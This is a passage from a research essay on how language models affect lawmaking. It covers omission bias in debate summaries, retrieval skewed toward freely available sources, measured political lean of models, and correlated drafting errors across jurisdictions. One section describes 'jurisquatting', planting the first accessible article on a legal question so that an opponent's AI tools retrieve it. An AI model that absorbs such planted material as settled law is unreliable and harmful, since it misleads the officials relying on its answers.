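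Uncertainty probably matters more for ordinary defaults. Lupia (1992) identified conditions under which voters with any uncertainty end up choosing between the status quo and the agenda setter's favourite policy, even if neither is close to what most of them want.

An official with a language model has an advantage over those voters because she can easily amend a draft. If she wants 50, she can type one sentence and have a new draft in seconds, which should bring the law closer to her ideal. But she has to know that 50 is possible. If she has seen only the current law and a draft at 75, she is left, like the voters, to accept or reject the draft, however easy it would be to amend.

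### Who disappears from a summary

Officials learn about many alternatives from hearings, debates and consultations, but they often read summaries instead of the full record. If a summary omits an option, officials can miss it before anyone starts drafting.

Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. They used old debates because they needed official translations of the transcripts to compare languages, and the Parliament later stopped publishing these. To measure how well a summary represented each speaker, they had a sixth model, Alibaba's Qwen3, extract everything the summary attributed to that speaker. They then scored how similar the extracted text was to the original speech, giving 0 to any speaker the summary left out. Three human experts checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged about 96%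 of them accurate.

The published regression coefficients imply the following scores for the first, middle and last speakers in a debate. "One step" means that the model summarised the whole debate at once, and "staged" means that it worked through the debate in several steps.

| Model | One step: first | Middle | Last | Staged: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
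| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

These are similarity scores, so 0.17 doesn't mean that 17% of a speech was kept. But Claude Sonnet 4 represented the opening speaker much better than one in the middle. GPT-5 had the smallest gap relative to its scores. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which are small enough to run on an ordinary office computer, favoured speakers at the end of the debate and left out many of those in the middle.

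The researchers also told the models to give equal attention to all speakers, which is probably what a conscientious official would try first. The instruction had no significant effect on the speaking-order gap in any of the five models. It may have done harm with GPT-5, where the coefficients imply lower scores throughout the debate, including a drop from 0.42 to 0.28 for the middle speaker.

Staged summaries worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from these. In Claude Sonnet 4's summaries, the gap between the first and middle speakers shrank from 0.28 to 0.12, partly because the summaries represented the first speaker less well. Phi-4 represented all the speakers almost equally, but poorly.

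Staging did little to reduce two other gaps, one by language and one by speaking order. Speakers of languages with less text online than English fared worse, most clearly in the Claude models' summaries, though speaking order had a larger effect than language in all five models. The language gap persisted when the models worked from the Parliament's own English translations. Some of it may come from those translations, which often passed through a third language, or from the similarity measure, which is less reliable for smaller languages.

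The party gap favoured groups left of centre. It appeared in both Claude models' summaries, and in Phi-4's once staging had reduced the number of speakers omitted entirely. Cunningham and colleagues traced the gap mainly to omission. The summaries left out more of what the other groups' members had said, but did not misrepresent them noticeably more. A conservative member who checked the summary might find her position reported accurately and not realise that the summary had left out more of her supporting arguments than of her opponents'.

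The speaking-order result is harder to interpret because the study has no human summaries for comparison. In the European Parliament, the members responsible for a bill and the speakers for the political groups usually talk early, so a human clerk might also give them more space. But the same models treated the speeches more evenly when they summarized them one at a time, so position in the text must explain at least part of the gap.

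A second study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), tested something closer to a public consultation. Researchers collected 300 written opinions from Americans on each of ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. They then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1, using a small model they had trained on ratings from 3,600 people and tested on ratings from another 900. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

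To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country. Summaries represented those who answered yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers then used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as one that welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. These scored lower too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Hardly any of the people who wrote them had described themselves as being in a minority. Groups of the same size picked at random differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart.

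Whether a summary should give rare views less space depends on what it is for. If an official wants to know how much support a tariff has, a view that one person holds should get less space than one that 400 people hold. But consultations also collect ideas, and the number of people who send in an idea is weak evidence of whether it would work. Among the more than 50,000 submissions on water reform that British officials sorted with Consult, a single engineer might have proposed the cheapest way to stop a leak, and a list of common themes would probably leave it out.

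Unlike the Parliament study, this one found no meaningful effect from the order of the opinions. Perhaps order matters less when the contributions are short, but neither study tested this. An office could check whether its summaries favour early submissions by shuffling the submissions and summarising them again.

### When one side of a dispute is easier to find

Many research and drafting tools search the web or a legal database before they answer, a step called retrieval. The model then writes its answer largely from the pages the search finds. If one side of a dispute has published openly and the other behind a paywall, the search may return only the open material. An official would then get a well-sourced answer that leaves out the paywalled side's argument. The search can also miss Caribbean statutes that nobody has put online.

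Charlotin (2026) gives a recent French example in *AI & Law Stuff*. If parliament doesn't settle the budget in time, the government may be able to adopt it by ordinance, without parliament's approval. This has never happened, and nobody is sure whether the Council of State (the country's highest administrative court) or the Constitutional Council (which normally reviews statutes) could review such a budget. Legal scholars have argued about this mostly in journals that charge for access, but Denys de Béchillon, a prominent constitutional lawyer, made the case for the Council of State in a free blog post.

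Charlotin put the question to a model through Harvey, a legal AI service. It answered that the Council of State was competent, relied mainly on de Béchillon's post, and acknowledged contrary views only later. Other models gave more careful answers, especially when he asked in French, and described the question as still open, but they also relied substantially on the post.

The paywall doesn't fully explain this, because a rival blog post arguing for the Constitutional Council was also freely available. The models cited that post in most of Charlotin's attempts, but rarely used it for more than background. He does not establish why, though de Béchillon's fame or the directness of his answer may have played a part. A reader who saw both posts cited would reasonably have assumed that the answer took both into account. Charlotin's tests were informal and he gives no counts, so they show that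 this can happen but not how often.

Public Sénat's *Budget 2027 : Sébastien Lecornu prêt à avoir recours au 49.3* (2026) reported on 2 December that the prime minister was ready to use article 49.3 of the constitution, which lets a government pass a budget without a vote unless the National Assembly brings the government down, and that he was keeping ordinances as a last resort. A ministry lawyer who relied on Harvey's answer to prepare for ordinances might plan for a challenge in the Council of State but not for one in the Constitutional Council.

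Charlotin also points out that people could exploit this deliberately. A lawyer with a pending case could publish the first accessible article on an obscure question so that the other side's AI tools would find it. He calls this "jurisquatting" and admits that it is hard to tell apart from ordinary scholarship. De Béchillon may have only wanted to inform the public, but a model that follows his post leaves out the same alternative whatever his motive was.

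### Whether models list fewer options than people do

None of this shows that an official who uses a model will see fewer options than one who doesn't. Without a model, she might have only an afternoon, a search engine and a bill from a neighbouring town to work with. When Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator without paid staff, used a model, it widened her search by bringing up California's approach to data protection.

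An ideal experiment would give experts and models the same problem, pool all the workable options, and count how many each side had missed. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) comes fairly close. The researchers took ten papers from a Chinese journal on social security, removed the policy recommendations, and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones from the rest of the text. Three experts then ranked both models' recommendations and the originals without knowing the source of each. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o ranked last on nine.

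In work on two policy papers, language models left out measures that human researchers had proposed and added others. For a paper on insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 proposed several measures that the researchers had not mentioned, including rewards for riders who keep paying contributions and self-service insurance terminals at delivery depots. But it left out two of theirs, a longer minimum contribution period for pensions and better cover for outpatient care. For a paper on families who look after disabled elderly relatives, the researchers proposed paid care leave and subsidies for carers, and GPT-4o mentioned neither. It did suggest lower thresholds for subsidies to disabled elderly people, which the researchers had not listed, and a campaign to promote filial piety.

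Each side omitted things the other included, so an official would have been better off with both lists than with either alone. DeepSeek-R1 had the broader list, but the experts rated it below the human researchers on controlling costs and risks. In the delivery riders case, it added its own feasibility assessment that described the costs as controllable and social resistance as likely to be low. An official might therefore see more options but learn less about why some would fail.

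The comparison probably favors DeepSeek-R1 somewhat. The human authors had written their recommendations in paragraphs, so Ke and colleagues condensed them into bullet points to match the models' format, using DeepSeek-R1 itself for the first pass. Other people checked that the meaning was preserved, but condensing tends to remove detail, which the experts valued. Ten papers is also a small sample, and much stronger models have since replaced both models tested. On the other hand, the human authors were specialists writing about their own research, and a hurried official would presumably have produced a shorter list.

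*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's recommendations with those in official reports on care homes, fostering and child protection. Experts rated 240 recommendations on a scale from 1 to 3. When GPT-4o had no example to copy, its recommendations averaged about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the reports' own recommendations. The experts judged about 60% of them actionable. Edwards and colleagues take this to mean that a model can offer a different perspective, which is plausible. But GPT-4o wrote recommendations for one piece of evidence at a time, so the experiment cannot show whether a full list from the model would have covered more or fewer alternatives than a human one.

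The models in both studies gave recommendations, but the seaside clerk asked for an ordinance. A law normally settles on one approach, so a model that could describe ten ways of dealing with holiday lets will still draft only one, perhaps with a related measure or two. If she had first asked for ten different approaches, the nightly tax would very likely have been among them. The list would also have defaults, much as the printed list of budget lines may have shaped how models divided the Spanish and German budgets. It would be weakest on options that depend on local knowledge, such as buying an empty hotel in the town. But asking for the list would take her about a minute, and she could show it to the council before anyone had committed to a draft.

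## Political lean, and whether it reaches a drafted text

When the seaside clerk asks for one ordinance, the model has to pick one of the ten approaches it could have listed. If its picks usually suit one political camp, its drafts have a political lean. Researchers have studied lean far more than any other default, and most find that models lean left, at least by American standards. How far they lean depends heavily on the method of measurement. Almost all of the studies measure lean in answers, essays and votes, and very few look at anything resembling a statute.

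### Quizzes, votes and readers' impressions

The oldest way to measure a model's political lean is to give it a political quiz written for people. In a popular one, the Political Compass Test, the respondent rates 62 statements on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

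Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave this test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models scored libertarian left on average, but the scores changed considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. They also changed when a model reasoned in ordinary prose before choosing. The researchers reconstructed the test's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, and switching the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.1 points on average, so switching three can move it by more than three points.

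A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues rotated the answer options so that random guessing would average out to zero on both axes, so a small model that barely understands the statements can look moderate. Zero is also not the average opinion of any real public. The test's formula sets the centre, and the test has hardly changed since 2001.

Votes on real motions are closer to lawmaking. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the preambles and arguments, leaving only the clauses that proposed action, and told each model to answer "for" or "against", with abstention also allowed on the Spanish motions. The models agreed most with left-wing and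 green parties and least with right-wing and far-right parties, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox.

The same researchers also placed the language models on a map that political scientists use for parties. They fitted a statistical model that predicts experts' ratings of the parties from the parties' votes, then applied it to the language models' votes. The language models look less one-sided on this map than in the agreement figures. In the Dutch case, they score about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, near the middle of a scale from 0 to 10. On the social axis they score about 5 to 6, while the progressive parties score 1 to 2, which puts the language models closer to the Christian Democrats than to the Greens. The mismatch may arise because agreement figures alone cannot separate ideology from a habit of voting yes. A language model that supported nearly every motion would agree most with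 whichever parties did the same.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept each motion the same but told the model that a particular party had proposed it. Support fell most consistently when they named a right-wing party, and GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in all three countries. If drafting works similarly, an aide who mentions her party in a request could get a less committed draft than a colleague from an opposing party. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the models only voted on texts that people had already written, and most of the models were very small or several years old.

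Some researchers instead ask readers how slanted an answer seems. This method detects loaded wording that a quiz would miss. But readers are likely to miss an omitted option, such as the nightly tax, and few would see anything political in a clause about who has to prove that a flat is a main home.

### IssueBench and realistic writing requests

People rarely give chatbots quizzes, but they often ask them to write things. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built the test *IssueBench* from real requests. They narrowed 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations to about 32,000 that touched on political issues. From these they extracted 212 issues, such as AI regulation, and 3,916 templates, which are writing requests with the issue removed. For example, one user had asked for a positive poem about Donald Trump's indictment. The template kept the request for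 a poem but dropped the subject and the word "positive".

Each issue came in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Combining the 212 issues, three versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 requests. The researchers ran 636,000 of these, using 1,000 of the templates, and collected five answers to each from eight models that were current in November 2024.

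Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled each answer as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. The researchers chose it because its labels best matched those that two of them had given 500 answers by hand. Most of its mistakes confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never labeled an argument for something as an argument against it. The researchers counted a model as having a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral version received the same label.

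All eight models had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues, counting consistent neutrality as a stance. GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 of the 212 issues. It was consistently neutral on 69, favourable on 67 and unfavourable on 44. Almost everybody would want a model to be negative about 25 of the 212 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Excluding those and the neutral issues leaves at least 86 on which GPT-4o-mini regularly took a side without being asked to. It wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

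Instructions overrode these defaults most of the time. GPT-4o-mini mostly complied on 167 of the 212 issues when asked for a favourable text, and on 197 when asked for an unfavourable one. The two models with the lowest compliance rates, both small, were at about 58%. Even when GPT-4o-mini took the requested side, it often included some of the opposing position. It did so consistently on 77 issues when asked to write in favour and on 86 when asked to write against.

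A strong default was also harder to override. Röttger and colleagues found that the more often GPT-4o-mini was purely favourable about an issue without instructions, the less often it was purely critical when asked for criticism (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

This may be the result that matters most for drafting. An unwanted concession in an essay is a sentence the user can delete, but in a bill it would be an exception, a delay or an extra condition with legal force. ChatGPT's negligence exception in Porto Alegre was a provision of this kind, though it may have had nothing to do with politics. Nobody seems to have tested whether models hedge more in bills that go against their default stances.

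To compare the models with parties, Röttger and colleagues matched 20 of the issues to polls on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote yes or no on political questions. They placed voters and models on one scale, from −1 (all against) to +1 (all for). On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, and they were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. They still differed from Democrats on some issues, such as the death penalty, where Democrats split almost evenly (−0.04) and the models leaned against it (about −0.5). On half of the issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. The volunteers are not a random sample of Americans, and the 20 issues are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of American politics.

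The eight models also had very similar defaults, which matters when many places use them for drafting. The largest average difference between any two was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where Qwen, a Chinese model, was neutral or favourable and the others were more critical.

All of this describes models from 2024, which few officials would use now.

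### A newspaper's test and its replication

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six newer models, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Schaul set out to check both President Trump's complaint that chatbots are biased against conservatives and the Democrats' fear that his policies would tilt them to the right. The Post sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both.

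OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab built on what it calls conservative principles, did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. These percentages are consistent with 30 answers per model, in which case Claude and Grok would differ by one answer.

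The Post had told the models to write at a ninth-grade level in no more than 30 words, without using the first person, mentioning the prompt or giving the essay a title. An independent replication with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 removed these instructions in stages. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
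| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed, for example, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so the same answer from a model is not evidence of a left-wing lean.

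For GPT-5.5, the instructions made a larger difference than the choice of questions. None of the instructions mentions politics, yet removing them accounts for 46 of the 64 percentage points between the first row and the last. The 30-word limit had an obvious effect, because it leaves little room for a second side. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title also seemed to matter, perhaps because the word "essay" prompts a one-sided argument, but that difference was within the margin of error.

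The lean persisted in the replication. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the answers to the remaining questions more finely. They found at least some preference for left-leaning arguments in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, and 21.1% of its answers did not treat right-leaning arguments seriously. Overall, they rated 67.4% of the answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left. They rated Claude Opus 4.8 as more balanced, with 81.1% of its answers even-handed, 15.8% centre-left and none further left.

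Both methods have weaknesses. Several of the Post's questions were loaded, such as one asking whether the government should decide what colleges teach or academic freedom should prevail. The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. The replication used models to judge models from the same two companies. The judges mostly agreed with each other and with spot checks by a person, but they could all share a blind spot. The 30% rule also removes the questions on which the parties are most unevenly matched, and a legislature may well have to vote on some of those.

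A more basic problem is that a model could present both sides in every answer and still not be neutral, because it could recommend the left-wing policy whenever someone made it choose. The headline figure of 15.8% doesn't account for this. The replication's finer scoring partly does, since it also counted final recommendations.

### The developers' own tests

AI companies, which have the most control over what the models do, also measure lean. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with paired requests. One request might ask the model to argue for a Democratic health policy, and the other for a Republican one. A grading model checks whether both answers are equally thorough, helpful and well supported. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics.

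Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic later reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, including of its own answers. Anthropic checked this with other graders, and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise had agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two models sometimes differed on what counts as treating both sides equally. Anthropic explains in an appendix that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but never made the argument the user had asked for, while Claude failed such pairs.

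The Claude models also ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service, which tells them to be politically balanced, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. This may have made Claude look somewhat better, and it means the scores describe Claude as people use it on Anthropic's website. A company that builds a drafting tool on Claude writes its own system prompt, and Anthropic doesn't require it to follow the same standard.

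For the clerk, though, the test's main limitation is that every request in the pairs takes a political side. The test measures how well a model serves people who already know what they want. It would not detect a model that argued well for both the landlords and the tenants on request, but wrote an ordinance favoring the tenants whenever nobody specified a side.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on roughly 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. A grading model looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly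 slanted questions and more on emotionally charged ones, especially the liberal versions.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The total includes answers on every subject, including recipes, translations and code, so the estimate is of little use for judging how often politically relevant answers lean. Neither company included requests for legislation among the kinds of task it described.

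### From answers to clauses

Gemini, which the US Department of Transportation wanted to use for drafting rules, was the most balanced model in the Post's test. But a rule can't present both sides, because its operative text has to give a landlord 14 days or 30 and put the burden of proof on somebody.

This makes the Post's test more relevant to drafting than its critics might think. The 30-word limit was unrealistic for a conversation, but it forced models to choose a side, as drafting a clause does. GPT-5.5 chose left-leaning arguments much more often when it didn't have room to give both sides. One explanation is that models have a mild lean that they usually offset by presenting both sides, so the lean shows when they can't. If so, a model's scores for even-handedness in conversation would overstate how neutral its drafts are.

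There is also reason to expect less lean in drafts than in the Post's answers, because an official has usually chosen a direction before she asks for a text. If she wants a bill that cuts a tax, the model will almost certainly write a tax cut, and IssueBench suggests that models mostly follow such instructions. Any lean would then have to be in the details, such as who qualifies, how long the cut lasts and which services lose money to pay for it.

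The nearest thing to a test of this is David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado asked 20 chat models for recommendations on 27 policy topics, including housing, immigration and energy. Each model received 30 requests per topic, 810 in total, which asked it, for example, to discuss how the United States could refine its policies on the topic. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Every chat model produced predominantly left-leaning recommendations.

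Rozado also compared the models' vocabulary with speeches in Congress. He picked 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans preferred, such as "balanced budget". All the chat models' texts were closer to the Democrats' usage. When he applied the method to a million news articles, the results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of the outlets' bias, which gives the method some support. But he notes that the Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. In a law, this kind of lean would probably appear in the title and purpose clause and have little direct effect on anyone's duties.

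The recommendations are better evidence, but they are still not statutory text. Asking a model to refine a policy invites proposals for government action, which American readers tend to label left-leaning. A recommendation to "expand access to affordable housing" also sounds left-wing, but its lean depends on whether the drafter subsidises tenants or abolishes zoning rules. The labels also came from a single model, which may not place the political centre where voters do.

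Rankings of individual models have not lasted. Rozado combined four measures and placed Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th out of 20, among the most biased. About a year and a half later, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Post's test. Google may have changed the model, or the two methods may measure different things. An office that chose its drafting tool from a published ranking could easily rely on a result that no longer holds.

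The small pension shares in the model-written budgets suggest that a model's political lean in discussion may also not predict what it does with a concrete task.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu compared six models' reasons for 15 Romanian bills with the official reasons. A judging model scored their closeness on a scale of 1 to 5. Bills that followed an EU directive or changed a procedure averaged 4.53, while a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's lack of local knowledge is a greater danger to legislators than a stable political lean.

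In one study, Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly matched the best model at identifying the right kinds of argument but was weaker on the facts, inventing article numbers and getting dates wrong. A busy member would see a memorandum with the right structure and tone and have little reason to check it further.

Still, the study can't establish that ignorance matters more than ideology, because it didn't measure ideology. The judging model scored only how closely the reasons matched the official ones. The models also worked from fixed operative text, so they couldn't change whom it favoured. Fifteen proposals is also a small sample, especially since the judging model tended to give longer answers higher scores.

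Ignorance and ideology may partly overlap. A model that doesn't know why a Romanian town wants to fund a monastery will probably fill the gap with the reasons or terms most common in its training data. If those come mostly from large, secular, English-speaking countries, its ignorance of Romania will give the draft a political lean. A legislator from a small country might then see more lean in a draft than any American test would predict.

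### Why models lean, and what neutral would mean

Part of the lean may come from the text that models learn from. Rozado tested six base models, which have been trained on that text but not yet tuned to act as assistants, and found that they leaned left only mildly. He suggests that journalists, academics and Wikipedia editors, who write some of the training text, lean left on average, but that their work is probably a small part of the total.

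The chat models leaned more than the base models, which suggests that tuning contributes to the lean. Developers need not have intended this. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to be truthful became more left-leaning, and they suggest that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be fair and kind, not because Democrats support it. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to train against racist output, and this training could make a model wary of ordinary conservative positions that appear near racist posts online. However, Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which would hide any lean they already had. The comparison therefore can't show how much tuning contributes.

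The owners of Arya and Grok wanted models that were not left-wing, yet both models gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. This suggests that most of the lean doesn't depend on the owner's politics. But Grok's answers on transgender rights were exclusively right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's position, and The Decoder infers that someone had intervened on that topic. An owner who can't easily change a model's overall lean may still be able to change its default on a single issue, which would be enough to steer a law on that issue.

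Some of what looks like lean may also be accuracy. If most economists think tariffs do more harm than good, a model that reports this will look left-wing when Republicans favour tariffs, but would have looked right-wing when they opposed them, so its measured lean could change even if its answer didn't. Lean also depends on the reader's country, since support for public health insurance is left-wing in the United States but uncontroversial in Canada.

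Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias. The common definitions work tolerably for conversation but give the seaside clerk little guidance. Helping both sides equally doesn't apply, because she has not taken a side. Splitting the difference between the housing draft's 90 nights and the visitor draft's 30 gives a definition of 60 nights, which would still cover the nurse on an eight-week contract. The midpoint also depends on which two drafts somebody chose. Expert opinion could help her predict what a cap would do to rents, but not decide whether residents should come before visitors. Perhaps the draft closest to neutral would leave the contested terms blank and list the choices, but she would then have to make eight decisions she may have hoped to avoid.

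### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to keep what he calls "woke" AI out of the US government. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In December, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy, told agencies to write this requirement into their contracts. The policy assumes that a supplier can adjust a model's defaults and that a customer can ask for this. Rozado's work supports the first assumption. His study included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which further training on slanted text had pushed in opposite directions, and he reports that such training is fairly cheap.

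Companies noticed the pressure. On the day OpenAI released its test in October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was unclear how a company could comply with the order. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's November announcement to the campaign against "woke AI". But the order can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had been training Claude for political balance since early 2024 and publishing bias results since February 2025.

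The order's effect on the models seems small so far. Researchers at the Brookings think tank gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. The Decoder drew a similar conclusion from the Post's results almost a year after the order.

The policy has two gaps when applied to drafting. First, an agency that wants proof of neutrality will presumably use tests like the ones above, but a model could pass all of them and still favour one side in the clauses it drafts. Second, the order's specific ban covers only partisan judgments that a developer builds in intentionally. If a model exempts small landlords because most of the statutes in its training data do, its developer has probably complied.

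## The same model drafting in many jurisdictions

When people draft laws separately, their errors partly cancel out. One town's drafter gives landlords too much time to repair a broken heater, another town's gives too little, and the national average ends up fairly close to what the councils would have chosen after more thought. If all the drafters use the same model, they may all err in the same direction.

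### How much cancels out

Suppose every town's draft contains a repair deadline. The draft's error is the gap between that deadline and the one the council would have chosen after a full debate. The standard deviation of these errors, s, measures their typical size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two towns. If r is 0, one town's error gives no clue to another's, and if r is 1, every town makes the same error.

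In the variance of the sum of n errors, each town contributes s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of towns contributes rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For 50 jurisdictions with r = 0, the variance of the average is s²/50, so its standard deviation is about 0.14s. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.51s² and the standard deviation is about 0.71s, five times as large.

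| Number of drafts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32s | 0.44s | 0.74s |
| 50 | 0.14s | 0.34s | 0.71s |
| 1,000 | 0.03s | 0.32s | 0.71s |

When drafters' errors are correlated, adding more drafters soon stops improving the average, as it would not if the errors were independent, because the standard deviation of the average never falls below s√r. If each town's error has a standard deviation s of six days and the correlation r between towns' errors is 0.5, each error has a shared part and a local part, both with a standard deviation of about 4.2 days. Averaging over 50 towns reduces the local part's standard deviation to about 0.6 days but leaves the shared part's at 4.2. Once the towns have settled on a model, the shared part is a fixed bias of unknown size and direction.

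Human drafters aren't independent either, since they study the same textbooks and copy laws from neighbouring jurisdictions. So the effect of a model depends on how far it raises r above the human level and on how many jurisdictions use it. If 25 of the 50 jurisdictions used the model, with r = 0.5 among them, and the others stayed independent, the figure would be 0.37s.

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), Atkinson and O'Bryan ran an AI-text detector on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. Four of the ten showed significant signs of AI writing by 2026, including the Chinese internet regulator, where the detector flagged 13% of the text on average. Documents about AI in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, showed no significant signs. Detectors can miss text that people have edited, but this suggests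 that r among American federal rules on AI still has little to do with models. Small governments may use models more, although the evidence comes from press releases, which are much easier to delegate than laws. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that models had written or substantially modified about 21% of the text in UN press releases from Latin American and Caribbean states by 2024, compared with 11% to 14% in several other regions.

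### What r would mean for a statute

No published study seems to have measured r for statutes. Measuring it would require comparing what the laws do, because similar-looking texts can decide cases differently. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), for example, examined nine model-written translations of ten EU provisions into formal logic, using a program to search for cases that two translations of the same provision would decide differently. Structural similarity between translations did not predict how much their decisions diverged.

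Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, though only for single numbers. They asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about legal reasonableness, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, and for how many months an employer may stop a former employee from working for a competitor. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

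The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and corporations more than the humans did. If that tendency carried over to drafting, it would be part of the shared error, which doesn't cancel out.

The human answers may have varied more than a drafter's choices would, because the participants were not lawyers and spent only about 16 seconds on each question on average. Patel and colleagues removed extreme answers from both groups, which should have reduced this extra variation. They also told the models to give a number without reasoning and gave them no local context, whereas a town would supply at least its name and perhaps its existing code.

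### Do different models write the same things?

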